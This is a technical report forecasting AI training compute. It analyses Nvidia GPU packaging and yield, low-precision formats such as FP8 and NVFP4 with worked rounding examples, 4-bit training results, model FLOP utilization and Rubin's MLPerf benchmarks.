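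The step from the H100 to Blackwell had the opposite result, with a larger gain per CoWoS wafer (1.4-fold) than per die (1.25-fold). The H100 package has six memory positions for one compute die, while Blackwell has eight for two, so a smaller share of Blackwell's interposer goes to memory. Throughput per unit of CoWoS area would fall if a designer added memory or chiplets faster than compute.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Panel-Level Packaging's Second Wave Meets Engineering Reality* cites the same loss at the wafer's edge as a reason to replace round wafers with rectangular panels. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Panel-Level Packaging*, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group expects TSMC to use panels of 310 by 310 millimetres. Each panel could hold 25 interposers of Rubin's size, about twice as many as a wafer, with only 36% more area. If TSMC made this change, forecasts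 that count packaging capacity in wafers would have to be converted.

Memory could also become the limit. In August 2026, TSMC's head of packaging, Jun He, said CoWoS capacity was very close to meeting demand and named memory and substrates as bottlenecks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). BF16 throughput per gigabyte of HBM has barely improved, from about 12 trillion operations per second for the H100 to 13 for Blackwell in GB200 and 14 for Rubin. The figure for B300 is only 9, because Nvidia added memory without adding BF16 throughput. In FP8, Rubin reaches 61 trillion per gigabyte, compared with 27 for Blackwell in GB200. These ratios are a rough guide to factory output, since a gigabyte of the newer HBM4 may take more work to make than a gigabyte of HBM3.

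### Yield and warping

A die of 800 square millimetres is likely to have a defect, but the defect does not always ruin it. Chip designers include spare copies of repeated blocks so that faulty ones can be switched off. Nvidia's Vera CPU, for example, has 91 cores on the die and uses 88, according to Chu and colleagues. Nvidia can do the same with a GPU's SMs.

A simple calculation shows how much spare SMs help. Assume an average of one randomly placed defect per 1,000 square millimetres. An 800-square-millimetre die then has 0.8 defects on average, and 45% of dies have none. Now assume that SMs fill 80% of the die, that each defect there disables one SM, and that the die has two spare SMs. About 83% of dies are then usable, so on a wafer with 60 dies, the spares increase the number of good ones from 27 to 50. The defect rate and the number of spares are assumptions, but the result is close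 to the top of Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85% for advanced processes. TSMC describes N3P's yield as comparable to N3E's, which is a good sign for the process but isn't specific to dies as large as Rubin's.

Packaging adds a different kind of loss, because one bad die can ruin the whole package. If TSMC mounted dies without testing them and 70% were good, only 49% of two-die packages and 24% of four-die packages would work. TSMC therefore tests dies before mounting them, but testing misses a few faults and assembly can cause others. If 1% of mounted dies fail, about 2% of two-die packages and 4% of four-die packages fail. One bad die would waste a good die and eight memory stacks in a Rubin package, or three good dies and 16 stacks in a four-die package with that much memory.

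Larger packages are also more likely to warp. Dies, bridges, wiring layers and the substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, and the stress can bend the package until connections fail. According to 3D InCites, SemiAnalysis believes this may have caused early Blackwell failures. 3D InCites also cites reports that Nvidia redesigned the GPU's top metal layers and solder bumps to improve yield. For Rubin, Nvidia added a stiffener and split the lid in two. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in an Intel test package 240 millimetres on each side, far larger than any current GPU.

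Packaging losses now seem manageable at Rubin's size. TSMC said in 2026 that its 5.5-reticle packages had yields above 98% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026), and Rubin's package is smaller. That yield is better than Blackwell's early trouble with CoWoS-L would suggest. A forecast can reasonably assume packaging losses of a few percent for two-die packages and should allow for more in larger ones.

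### What 100,000 wafers provide

If TSMC makes 100,000 wafers of compute dies a year and each wafer provides 60 usable dies, it produces six million dies a year. Sixty is optimistic, since only about 60 whole dies fit on a wafer, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The table gives the combined peak throughput of these dies and the number of CoWoS wafers needed to package them, ignoring packaging losses.

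| GPU | Packages | BF16, FLOP/s | FP8, FLOP/s | CoWoS wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6 million | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² | 214,000 |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 3 million | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²² | 188,000 |
| Rubin | 3 million | 1.2 × 10²² | 5.3 × 10²² | 250,000 |

At a more realistic 40 usable dies per wafer, every figure in the table would be a third lower. Rubin's advantage over Blackwell would stay the same unless their yields differed.

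Rubin needs a third more CoWoS wafers than Blackwell for the same number of dies. With only the 188,000 CoWoS wafers that Blackwell needs, TSMC could package 2.25 million Rubin GPUs, leaving a quarter of the dies unused. Their total BF16 throughput would be 9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 1.2 times Blackwell's. The gain from switching to Rubin therefore depends on whether dies or packaging are scarce.

| Scarce input | BF16 gain, GB200 to Rubin | FP8 gain, GB200 to Rubin |
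|---|---|---|
| Wafers for compute dies | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Gigabytes of HBM | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Compared with B300, which has as much memory as Rubin, the gains per gigabyte would be 1.6 and 3.5. The row for compute-die wafers has become more relevant this year. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) forecasts that AI chips will take 36% of 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, up from 5% in 2025.

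Splitting a four-die package into two packages with two dies each, as Nvidia reportedly decided to do with Rubin Ultra, halves the speed of each GPU but doesn't change the total compute from the same wafers. At Rubin's speed, a four-die package performs 8 PFLOP/s in BF16, so the same six million dies make 1.5 million packages that provide 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. With two dies per package, they make three million packages at 4 PFLOP/s each, for the same total.

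Packaging could make the split slightly favourable. TrendForce puts the four-die package at 7.5 to 8 reticles. At most six squares of that size fit on a CoWoS wafer, for 24 compute dies, as many as in 12 Rubin packages. Five is more likely with realistic gaps between them, for 20 dies. The smaller packages would also lose about 2% of their dies to failures instead of 4%, under the 1% failure rate assumed above.

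## Choosing which number format to count for training

The gain from Blackwell to Rubin depends on the number format, and the format matters even more within a single chip, since Rubin's NVFP4 peak is 8.75 times its BF16 peak. A forecaster can't simply use the NVFP4 peak, because fewer bits mean larger rounding errors, and developers keep part of the work in BF16 to limit their effect.

### Why fewer bits give more throughput

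A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the digits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the digits. The size of a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. BF16 has eight significant digits, counting a leading 1 that it doesn't store, so the circuit combines 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of bits. The more precise version of FP8 needs 4 × 4 = 16, and FP4 needs 2 × 2 = 4.

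The rest of the circuit shrinks less, because Tensor Cores add up the products in FP32, a 32-bit format, even when the inputs have four bits. Halving the bits has therefore usually doubled throughput instead of quadrupling it. Designers can choose other ratios, as Nvidia did for FP4 on B300 and FP8 on Rubin.

Values with fewer bits also take less time and energy to move. An FP8 value takes half as much memory as a BF16 value, so the same memory bandwidth delivers twice as many values to the Tensor Cores. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov et al., 2025) estimates that 4-bit multiplication on the B200 uses roughly half as much energy as 8-bit.

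### The formats bit by bit

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap to the next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/128 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1/8 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 1/4 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1/2 |

Except for values close to zero, each number equals ±2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa fraction). The bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. In E4M3 the bias is 7, so the bits 0 1100 011 represent 2^(12 − 7) × (1 + 3/8), or 44.

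FP8 has two versions because the values in training differ in range. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), which defined them, recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which show how each weight should change. Gradients vary more in size, so they benefit from E5M2's extra exponent bit.

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Rounding directly to those values would make most useful matrices too inaccurate, so NVFP4 adds scales. It divides a matrix into blocks of 16 neighbouring values and gives each block an 8-bit scale in E4M3. The whole matrix also has a scale in FP32, which keeps the block scales within E4M3's range. Sixteen 4-bit values and one 8-bit scale take 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value. MXFP4, an older open standard, uses blocks of 32 values and allows only powers of two as scales.

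### Rounding a block by hand

Under the formulas in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a matrix's scale is its largest value divided by 6 × 448, where 6 is the maximum of FP4 and 448 is the maximum of E4M3. If the largest value is 26.88, the scale is 0.01.

In a block whose largest value is 2.70, the block scale should be 2.70 / 6 = 0.45, which maps 2.70 onto FP4's maximum of 6. Dividing 0.45 by the matrix scale of 0.01 gives 45, but E4M3 has no values between 44 and 48, so the chip stores 44. The actual scale is therefore 44 × 0.01 = 0.44. The chip divides every value in the block by 0.44 and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value. The table shows this for six of the block's 16 values.

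| Original | Divided by 0.44 | Nearest FP4 value | Recovered value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 6.14 | 6 | 2.64 | −0.06 |
| −1.50 | −3.41 | −3 | −1.32 | +0.18 |
| 1.20 | 2.73 | 3 | 1.32 | +0.12 |
| 0.50 | 1.14 | 1 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

The overall error is about 8% of the size of the original values (comparing root mean squares), which is typical. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean squared error on random values from a bell curve that corresponds to about 9.5% of the standard deviation.

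An outlier makes the error much worse. If the matrix's largest value, 26.88, were in this block, the scale would rise to 4.48. Then 2.70 and 1.20 would both become 2.24, −1.50 would become −2.24, and the three smallest values would become zero.

### Keeping 4-bit training stable

Most of the computation in training happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications. The forward pass calculates the layer's output, and the backward pass calculates one gradient to send to the previous layer and another to update the weights. Nvidia's 2025 recipe runs all three in NVFP4 and uses four methods to limit the resulting errors.

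The first is to leave sensitive layers in higher precision. When Nvidia used FP4 in every linear layer, training diverged, meaning that the model got worse instead of better. The final layers caused most of the instability. For its 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end, though a test with fewer BF16 layers also remained stable. Attention, normalization and the output layer also stayed in BF16 or FP32. Better rounding hasn't yet removed this need. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best methods available, but their 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) when all its linear layers used NVFP4.

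Stochastic rounding deals with rounding errors that add up over many updates. Rounding to the nearest value turns a scaled gradient of 2.2 into 2 every time, so the missing 0.2 never reaches the weights. Stochastic rounding gives 2 80% of the time and 3 the other 20%, for an average of 2.2. Each result is less accurate, however, and Panferov and colleagues measured a mean squared error about 2.6 times that of nearest rounding. Nvidia therefore uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when Nvidia applied it to weights or activations.

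Random Hadamard transforms spread out outliers before rounding. The transform replaces a group of values with their scaled sums and differences. With four values, it turns (8, 1, 0, −1) into (4, 4, 5, 3), which reduces the largest from 8 to 5. Applying the same transform to both matrices in a multiplication leaves their product unchanged apart from rounding. Random sign flips make a regular pattern of outliers less likely to survive. Nvidia transforms groups of 16 values, and only in the multiplication that calculates weight updates, because the transform made results worse elsewhere.

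Nvidia's two-dimensional scaling gives each 16 × 16 square of weights one scale, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. The forward pass reads the weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass along its columns, so if each scale covered 16 values in a line, the two passes would round the same weights differently. The gradients would then be computed for a slightly different model from the one that produced the output.

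Sharing one scale among 256 values instead of 16 makes each weight less accurate. In Panferov and colleagues' test, it raised the mean squared error by 38%. Agrusa and colleagues got lower loss by returning to blocks of 16 and rounding the weights again for the backward pass, so the best recipe is still changing.

### FP8 and the first precision scaling laws

Developers had a similar argument over FP8. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to train DeepSeek-V3, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes as the first large open-source model to use FP8 in training. DeepSeek gave separate scales to small groups of values. It also regularly moved running totals into FP32, because Hopper's Tensor Cores add FP8 products with limited precision. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts of the model in higher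 precision.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models and found a relative difference in loss of less than 0.25%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. DeepSeek didn't train a BF16 copy of the full model, which would have been very expensive. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough, DeepSeek wouldn't have had to write its own software for the multiplications.

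Meanwhile, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to calculate the best number of bits. They trained 465 small language models at various precisions and found that low precision acts like a reduction in model size. A model with N parameters trained in P bits performs like one with

**N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

parameters, where γ measures the model's sensitivity to rounding. They assumed that cost falls in proportion to the number of bits, and found the best value at 7 to 8 bits. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

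These results don't rule out NVFP4. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula mostly to whole-number formats, rounded only in the forward pass, and tested models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and moved the best precision to about 4 bits. The best precision therefore depends on the training method as well as the hardware.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) predicts that at low precision, additional training data eventually makes a model worse. This would matter for modern models, which developers often train on hundreds of tokens per parameter.

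### The first long runs in 4 bits

In 2025, Nvidia tested this directly by training a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, more than 800 per parameter, and comparing it with an FP8 version. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when Nvidia lowered the learning rate (the size of each update), but the predicted reversal didn't appear.

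| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Math average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Code average | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Commonsense average | 77.29 | 76.75 |

These scores are too noisy to show whether a 1.5% loss gap matters. Agrusa and colleagues trained each of two other models three times with the same recipe, and code scores varied by 5.6% to 6.8% between runs. The 12-billion-parameter model's relative code deficit of 4.8% is smaller than that, so it could be chance. Likewise, equal scores on MMLU-Pro don't prove that NVFP4 did no harm. Loss is a more sensitive measure, since it varied by less than 0.1% between the repeated runs.

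Work outside Nvidia has mostly used smaller models. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found average benchmark accuracy comparable to BF16. Castro and colleagues, mainly at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, ran every linear layer in MXFP4. Their fitted formula implies that a model trained this way performs as if it had 64% of its parameters and 94% of its data.

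A developer using FP4 would need 1 / (0.64 × 0.94) = 1.66 times as many operations to match the FP8 loss by enlarging both the model and its training data. Castro and colleagues measured FP4 training at up to about 1.8 times the speed of FP8 on a gaming GPU, so the net gain was at most about 8%. The efficiencies of 0.64 and 0.94 come from models with 30 million parameters, and the formula may be too optimistic for long runs. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) found that the formula underestimated the loss at the largest data budget when the backward pass used NVFP4 with stochastic rounding.

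### The largest 4-bit models of 2026

By 2026, Nvidia had used NVFP4 to pretrain its largest model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on 20 trillion tokens. The company said this was, to its knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have trained larger models in FP4 without publishing the details.

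To measure the effect of NVFP4, Nvidia copied the partly trained model at three points, switched each copy to BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. It didn't train a separate model entirely in BF16. The average gap was below 0.4%, which probably understates how much NVFP4 raises the loss, because 74 billion tokens in BF16 may not undo the effects of trillions in 4 bits. The result at 16 trillion tokens also deserves little weight, because the gap shrank to 0.03% while both versions were heading toward divergence.

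The run diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, came after Nvidia had reduced the precision used to add up gradients for the output layer from FP32 to BF16 to save communication time. Going back to FP32 fixed the problem. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 didn't stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't the immediate cause, though the earlier 4-bit training could have contributed. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate sooner and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

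The finished base model scored 79.07 on MMLU-Pro, while the best of four other open models scored 69.15. This shows that training in NVFP4 can produce a strong model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format because the models also differ in data and design.

There is some evidence that the loss gap shrinks as training grows. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the fitted gap between FP4 and BF16 fell with more compute across a series of models with up to 324 million parameters, although it didn't disappear. A 124-billion-parameter model in the same paper still had a measurable gap.

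### How much compute buys back the lost quality

We can convert a loss gap into a compute penalty by estimating how many more tokens would close it. Nvidia's comparison of two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, gives a rough conversion rate. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, the final loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so closing a gap of one percentage point took about 36% more compute. The table applies that rate to the published gaps.

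| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap | Extra tokens to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5%, against FP8 | 59% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2%, against BF16 | 45% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | 0.8%, against BF16 | 28% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | 0.4%, against BF16 copies | 13% |

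The rate is probably too low for the largest models. As a model improves, a larger share of its remaining loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself, so removing each further percentage point takes more compute. Even so, these penalties are much smaller than the increase in peak throughput.

Developers can also reduce the penalty by finishing training in higher precision. When Nvidia switched only the forward pass of the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the final gap fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. The switch moved only about 6% of the run's total computation to BF16.

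### The speedup when only part of the work uses NVFP4

The operations that remain in BF16 take up a large share of the time because they run so much more slowly. Suppose 85% of operations run in NVFP4 on Rubin, at 8.75 times the BF16 rate, and 15% run in BF16. Compared with a run entirely in BF16, the time needed is

**0.85 / 8.75 + 0.15 = 0.097 + 0.15 = 0.247**

and the speedup is 1 / 0.247, or about 4. The BF16 operations are 15% of the work but take 61% of the time. An infinitely fast NVFP4 circuit would raise the speedup only to 6.7.

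| Share of operations in NVFP4 | Speedup over BF16 on Rubin |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 3.4 |
| 85% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.9 |
| 95% | 6.3 |

The 85% share may be too high. It matches Nvidia's advice to leave about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision, but attention and other parts of the model also use BF16. Nvidia kept several other groups of layers out of NVFP4 for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which tests a different 4-bit format, estimates that the layers it converts hold about 77% of the parameters in Llama3-8B and about 75% of the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. If operations split in the same proportions, the speedup is closer to 3.

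The share could also understate the gain, because some of the remaining work can use FP8, which Nvidia's recipe allows for the sensitive final layers. With 85% of operations in NVFP4, 10% in FP8 and 5% in BF16, the speedup on Rubin would be 5.9x.

Measured speedups are lower than the calculated ones because the chip also has to find scales, transform values and round them. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an end-to-end gain of about 20% over BF16 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Panferov and colleagues measured a gain of more than 80% for a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger matrices help because the extra steps take a smaller share of the time. In the same researchers' tests on the B200, linear layers became faster than BF16 only at the sizes typical of 3-billion-parameter models, and reached a speedup of 2.5 times at 22 billion.

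A small speedup may not make up for the lost quality. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a run with linear layers in NVFP4 and attention partly in FP8 processed 11% more tokens per second than BF16, but its loss after 100 billion tokens was 2.2% higher. By the exchange rate above, closing that gap would take about twice as many tokens, so BF16 would have reached the same loss sooner.

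### Which format to use in the forecast

The table applies the 85% share to each generation, with the other 15% in BF16. It gives dense PFLOP/s per package, before utilization losses.

| GPU | All BF16 | 85% FP8 | 85% NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.7 | Not supported |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| B300 in GB300 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Rubin | 4 | 11.6 | 16.2 |
| Rubin ÷ GB200 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

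In mixed-precision training, Rubin's advantage over GB200 is smaller than its gains in peak FP8 and NVFP4 throughput, because part of the work still runs in BF16, where throughput improved less.

On Rubin, moving 85% of the work from FP8 to NVFP4 raises throughput by a factor of 1.4, although the NVFP4 peak is twice the FP8 peak. A loss gap of about 1.1% relative to FP8 would cancel that gain. The 13% penalty estimated for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* would reduce the gain to a factor of about 1.2.

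FP8 with some BF16 is therefore the best central assumption. Developers have already used it in large-scale training, and making up for its loss gap of at most 0.25% would take no more than about 8% more tokens. All-BF16 training is a reasonable low case. For the high case, a forecaster can divide the NVFP4 column by 1.13, which gives 14.3 PFLOP/s for Rubin. The high case could rise further if developers learn to move more of the remaining BF16 work into FP8.

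## Estimating how much of peak throughput training achieves

With 85% of its work in FP8, a Rubin GPU would perform 11.6 PFLOP/s if its arithmetic circuits were never idle. In practice, they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, for another GPU to finish, or for the processor to launch the next task. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of useful training operations per second divided by the chip's peak throughput.

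The useful operations follow from the size of the model. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass has two matrix multiplications of the same size, one for each gradient, and adds four more. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 6N operations per token, which gives

**MFU = 6 × N × tokens per second per GPU / peak FLOP/s per GPU**

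In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the active parameters, those used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion, so each token takes 6 × 37 billion, or 2.2 × 10¹¹, operations. In June 2026, Nvidia reported training it at 6,338 tokens per second on each B300 in a GB300 rack. That comes to 1.41 PFLOP/s, or 28% of the chip's dense FP8 peak. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 25 PFLOP/s, five times that peak.

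Nvidia's own figure for the same test is 1.65 PFLOP/s, or 33% of the peak. The extra 17% probably comes from work that the 6N rule omits, mainly attention and an additional layer that predicts a second token ahead. Attention's share of the operations grows with the length of the text. It was only about 2% in the pretraining of Beam, an open model from Reflection AI, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

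MFU also leaves out repeated work. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results after the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recalculating everything raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, but MFU still counts only six, so a chip running at 40% of its peak throughput has an MFU of 30%.

### One run, four utilization figures

An MFU means little without the peak behind it. The table divides Nvidia's 1.65 PFLOP/s by four peaks of the same B300.

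| Peak used | Dense PFLOP/s | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 | 66% |
| 85% FP8, 15% BF16 | 4.3 | 38% |
| FP8 | 5 | 33% |
| NVFP4 | 15 | 11% |

Multiplying the 66% by an FP8 peak would give twice the real throughput. It is safest to convert every published MFU back into FLOP/s and divide by a new peak only at the end.

### The roofline model

Most idle time inside a single chip comes from slow delivery of data. The roofline model, which computer scientists introduced in 2009 for ordinary multicore processors, expresses this limit as

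**attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (operations per byte × bytes per second)**

Attainable speed rises with the number of operations a task performs per byte, then levels off at the chip's peak throughput. It reaches that peak when operations per byte equal peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth. A task with fewer operations per byte leaves Tensor Cores idle, however well a programmer writes it.

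The next table gives the corner for each generation. The A100 and H200 rows use bandwidths from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and the other rows use the specifications given earlier.

| GPU | BF16, FLOP per byte | FP8, FLOP per byte | FP4, FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 160 | None | None |
| H100 | 300 | 590 | None |
| H200 | 210 | 410 | None |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 310 | 625 | 1,250 |
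| B300 in GB300 | 310 | 625 | 1,880 |
| Rubin | 210 | 910 | 1,820 |

In the fastest format each chip supports, the requirement tripled between the H100 and Rubin, from 590 to 1,820. In BF16, it fell by a third from Blackwell to Rubin because Nvidia increased memory bandwidth more than BF16 throughput. Rubin should therefore keep its BF16 circuits busy more easily than Blackwell does, but its FP8 circuits less easily. With the 22 TB/s of bandwidth that Nvidia first announced, Rubin's NVFP4 requirement would have been about 1,590.

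### Which parts of a training step fall below the line

Large matrix multiplications pass the test because they reuse each value many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, all in BF16, it moves 6n² bytes, so it performs n/3 operations per byte. Rubin then needs matrices of at least about 625 × 625 to pass. With FP8 inputs and a BF16 result, the ratio is n/2 and the minimum n is about 1,820. With NVFP4 inputs, the minimum is about 2,850 on Rubin, compared with 1,950 on the Blackwell GPU in GB200.

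Mixture-of-experts models come closer to the limit because they divide their layers into many small matrices. *LatentMoE* (2026) uses the example of Qwen3-235B, where each layer has 128 experts, each token goes to eight of them, and each expert's matrices measure 4,096 × 1,536. For one of these matrices in NVFP4, the formula above gives a minimum of about 750 tokens per expert on GB200 and 2,300 on Rubin.

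Training usually supplies enough tokens. If 64 GPUs each contribute one sequence of 4,096 tokens, an expert receives 16,384 on average. But experts cannot get much smaller without putting peak throughput out of reach. If their matrices were half as wide, the ratio would stay below 1,640 operations per byte no matter how many tokens arrived, and Rubin could not reach its NVFP4 peak unless the software combined several steps to avoid memory traffic.

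| Part of a training step | Operations per byte | Rubin's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 × 8,192 multiplication, FP8 | 4,100 | 910 |
| Expert matrix with 16,384 tokens, FP8 | 1,670 | 910 |
| Expert matrix with 256 tokens, FP8 | 400 | 910 |
| Weight update, 32-bit values | About 0.4 | 210 or more |
| Adding two lists of BF16 values | 0.17 | 210 or more |

The last two rows are far below the line. Adding two BF16 values takes one operation but moves six bytes, so Rubin can do at most 3.2 trillion such additions per second, less than 0.1% of its BF16 peak. Normalization and the rounding steps of NVFP4 have the same problem. These tasks take time even though they add almost nothing to the operation count.

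The share of training time spent on matrix multiplications depends on the model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's training software, found that they took about 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token. They took less than half of the time for DeepSeek-V3, so its utilization could not exceed 50% even if the multiplications ran at full speed.

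Factors other than memory bandwidth account for some of the remaining time. In Nvidia's tests, choosing an expert for each token and regrouping the tokens added about 9% to the time of a layer. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so some GPUs finish early and sit idle. Small matrices also give the CPU more separate tasks to launch. Communication between GPUs, mostly within the rack, also takes time.

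Rubin also calculates the exponentials in attention faster. Ibarra and colleagues report that the chip again doubles the BF16 rate per clock cycle in each streaming multiprocessor but leaves the 32-bit rate unchanged.

### Measured throughput on Hopper and Blackwell

The table converts published results to PFLOP/s per GPU. Each percentage uses the dense peak of the listed format.

| GPU | Model | Format | Type of run | PFLOP/s per GPU | Utilization |
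|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1 405B | BF16 | Real training, up to 16,384 GPUs | 0.38–0.43 | 38–43% |
| H100 | DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | Speed test | 0.37 | 19% |
| GB200 | DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | Speed test, March 2026 | 1.05 | 21% |
| B300 | DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | Speed test, March 2026 | 1.23 | 25% |
| B300 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly FP8 | Speed test, June 2026 | 1.65 | 33% |
| B300 | Beam | BF16 | Real training, 6,144 GPUs | 0.41–0.47 | 18–21% |

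Forecasters have often assumed that training achieves about 40% of peak throughput. The Llama result is a good reason to assume this, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites it for the same purpose. But that result is for a dense model trained in BF16, and most large open models are now mixtures of experts. On the H100, DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 achieved no more FLOP/s than Llama had in BF16, although the FP8 peak is twice as high.

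The speed tests are optimistic in one respect. For the March results, Nvidia forced the software to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which a real run can only approximate.

Beam's results come from a complete run, in which Reflection trained a model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days. MFU was 21% in steady operation but averaged 18% because throughput took a while to recover after each restart. Reflection calculated these figures using a peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s. With the 2.5 PFLOP/s in Nvidia's rack table, they would be 19% and 16%. MFU does not include the further 23% of the time lost to failures and other interruptions.

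The published totals are consistent with these figures. Six times the active parameters times the tokens is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 13% of what 6,144 GPUs could have done at peak in 21.9 days. Multiplying the 18% MFU by the 77% of time that was productive gives a similar 14%.

Reflection also measured 13.7% when it trained Beam on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and 7.7% at 512,000 tokens. The actual decline is smaller, because Reflection left attention out of its operation count, and attention takes up far more of the work in long texts.

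Beam's 18% is probably low for a large developer. Beam was Reflection's first open model, and the company kept part of the calculation in 32-bit numbers, which increases memory traffic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the largest models but have not published comparable figures.

### Rubin's first MLPerf results

No one has published Rubin's MFU from a real training run yet, but benchmark times are available. MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with B300 on seven tasks in the November 2026 round.

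| Task | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B, pretraining | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

All of these are well below Rubin's 3.5-fold advantage in peak FP8 throughput and below its 2.3-fold advantage in NVFP4. The DeepSeek-V3 task matters most for a forecast of pretraining. Rubin finished it in 4.14 minutes and B300 in 8.03, a ratio of 1.94.

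MLCommons (2026) designed this task to resemble the middle of a long run. Training starts from an existing checkpoint because early in training the experts receive very uneven shares of the tokens, and that phase would have taken about half of the measured time. Each update must use at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, as in DeepSeek's original training.

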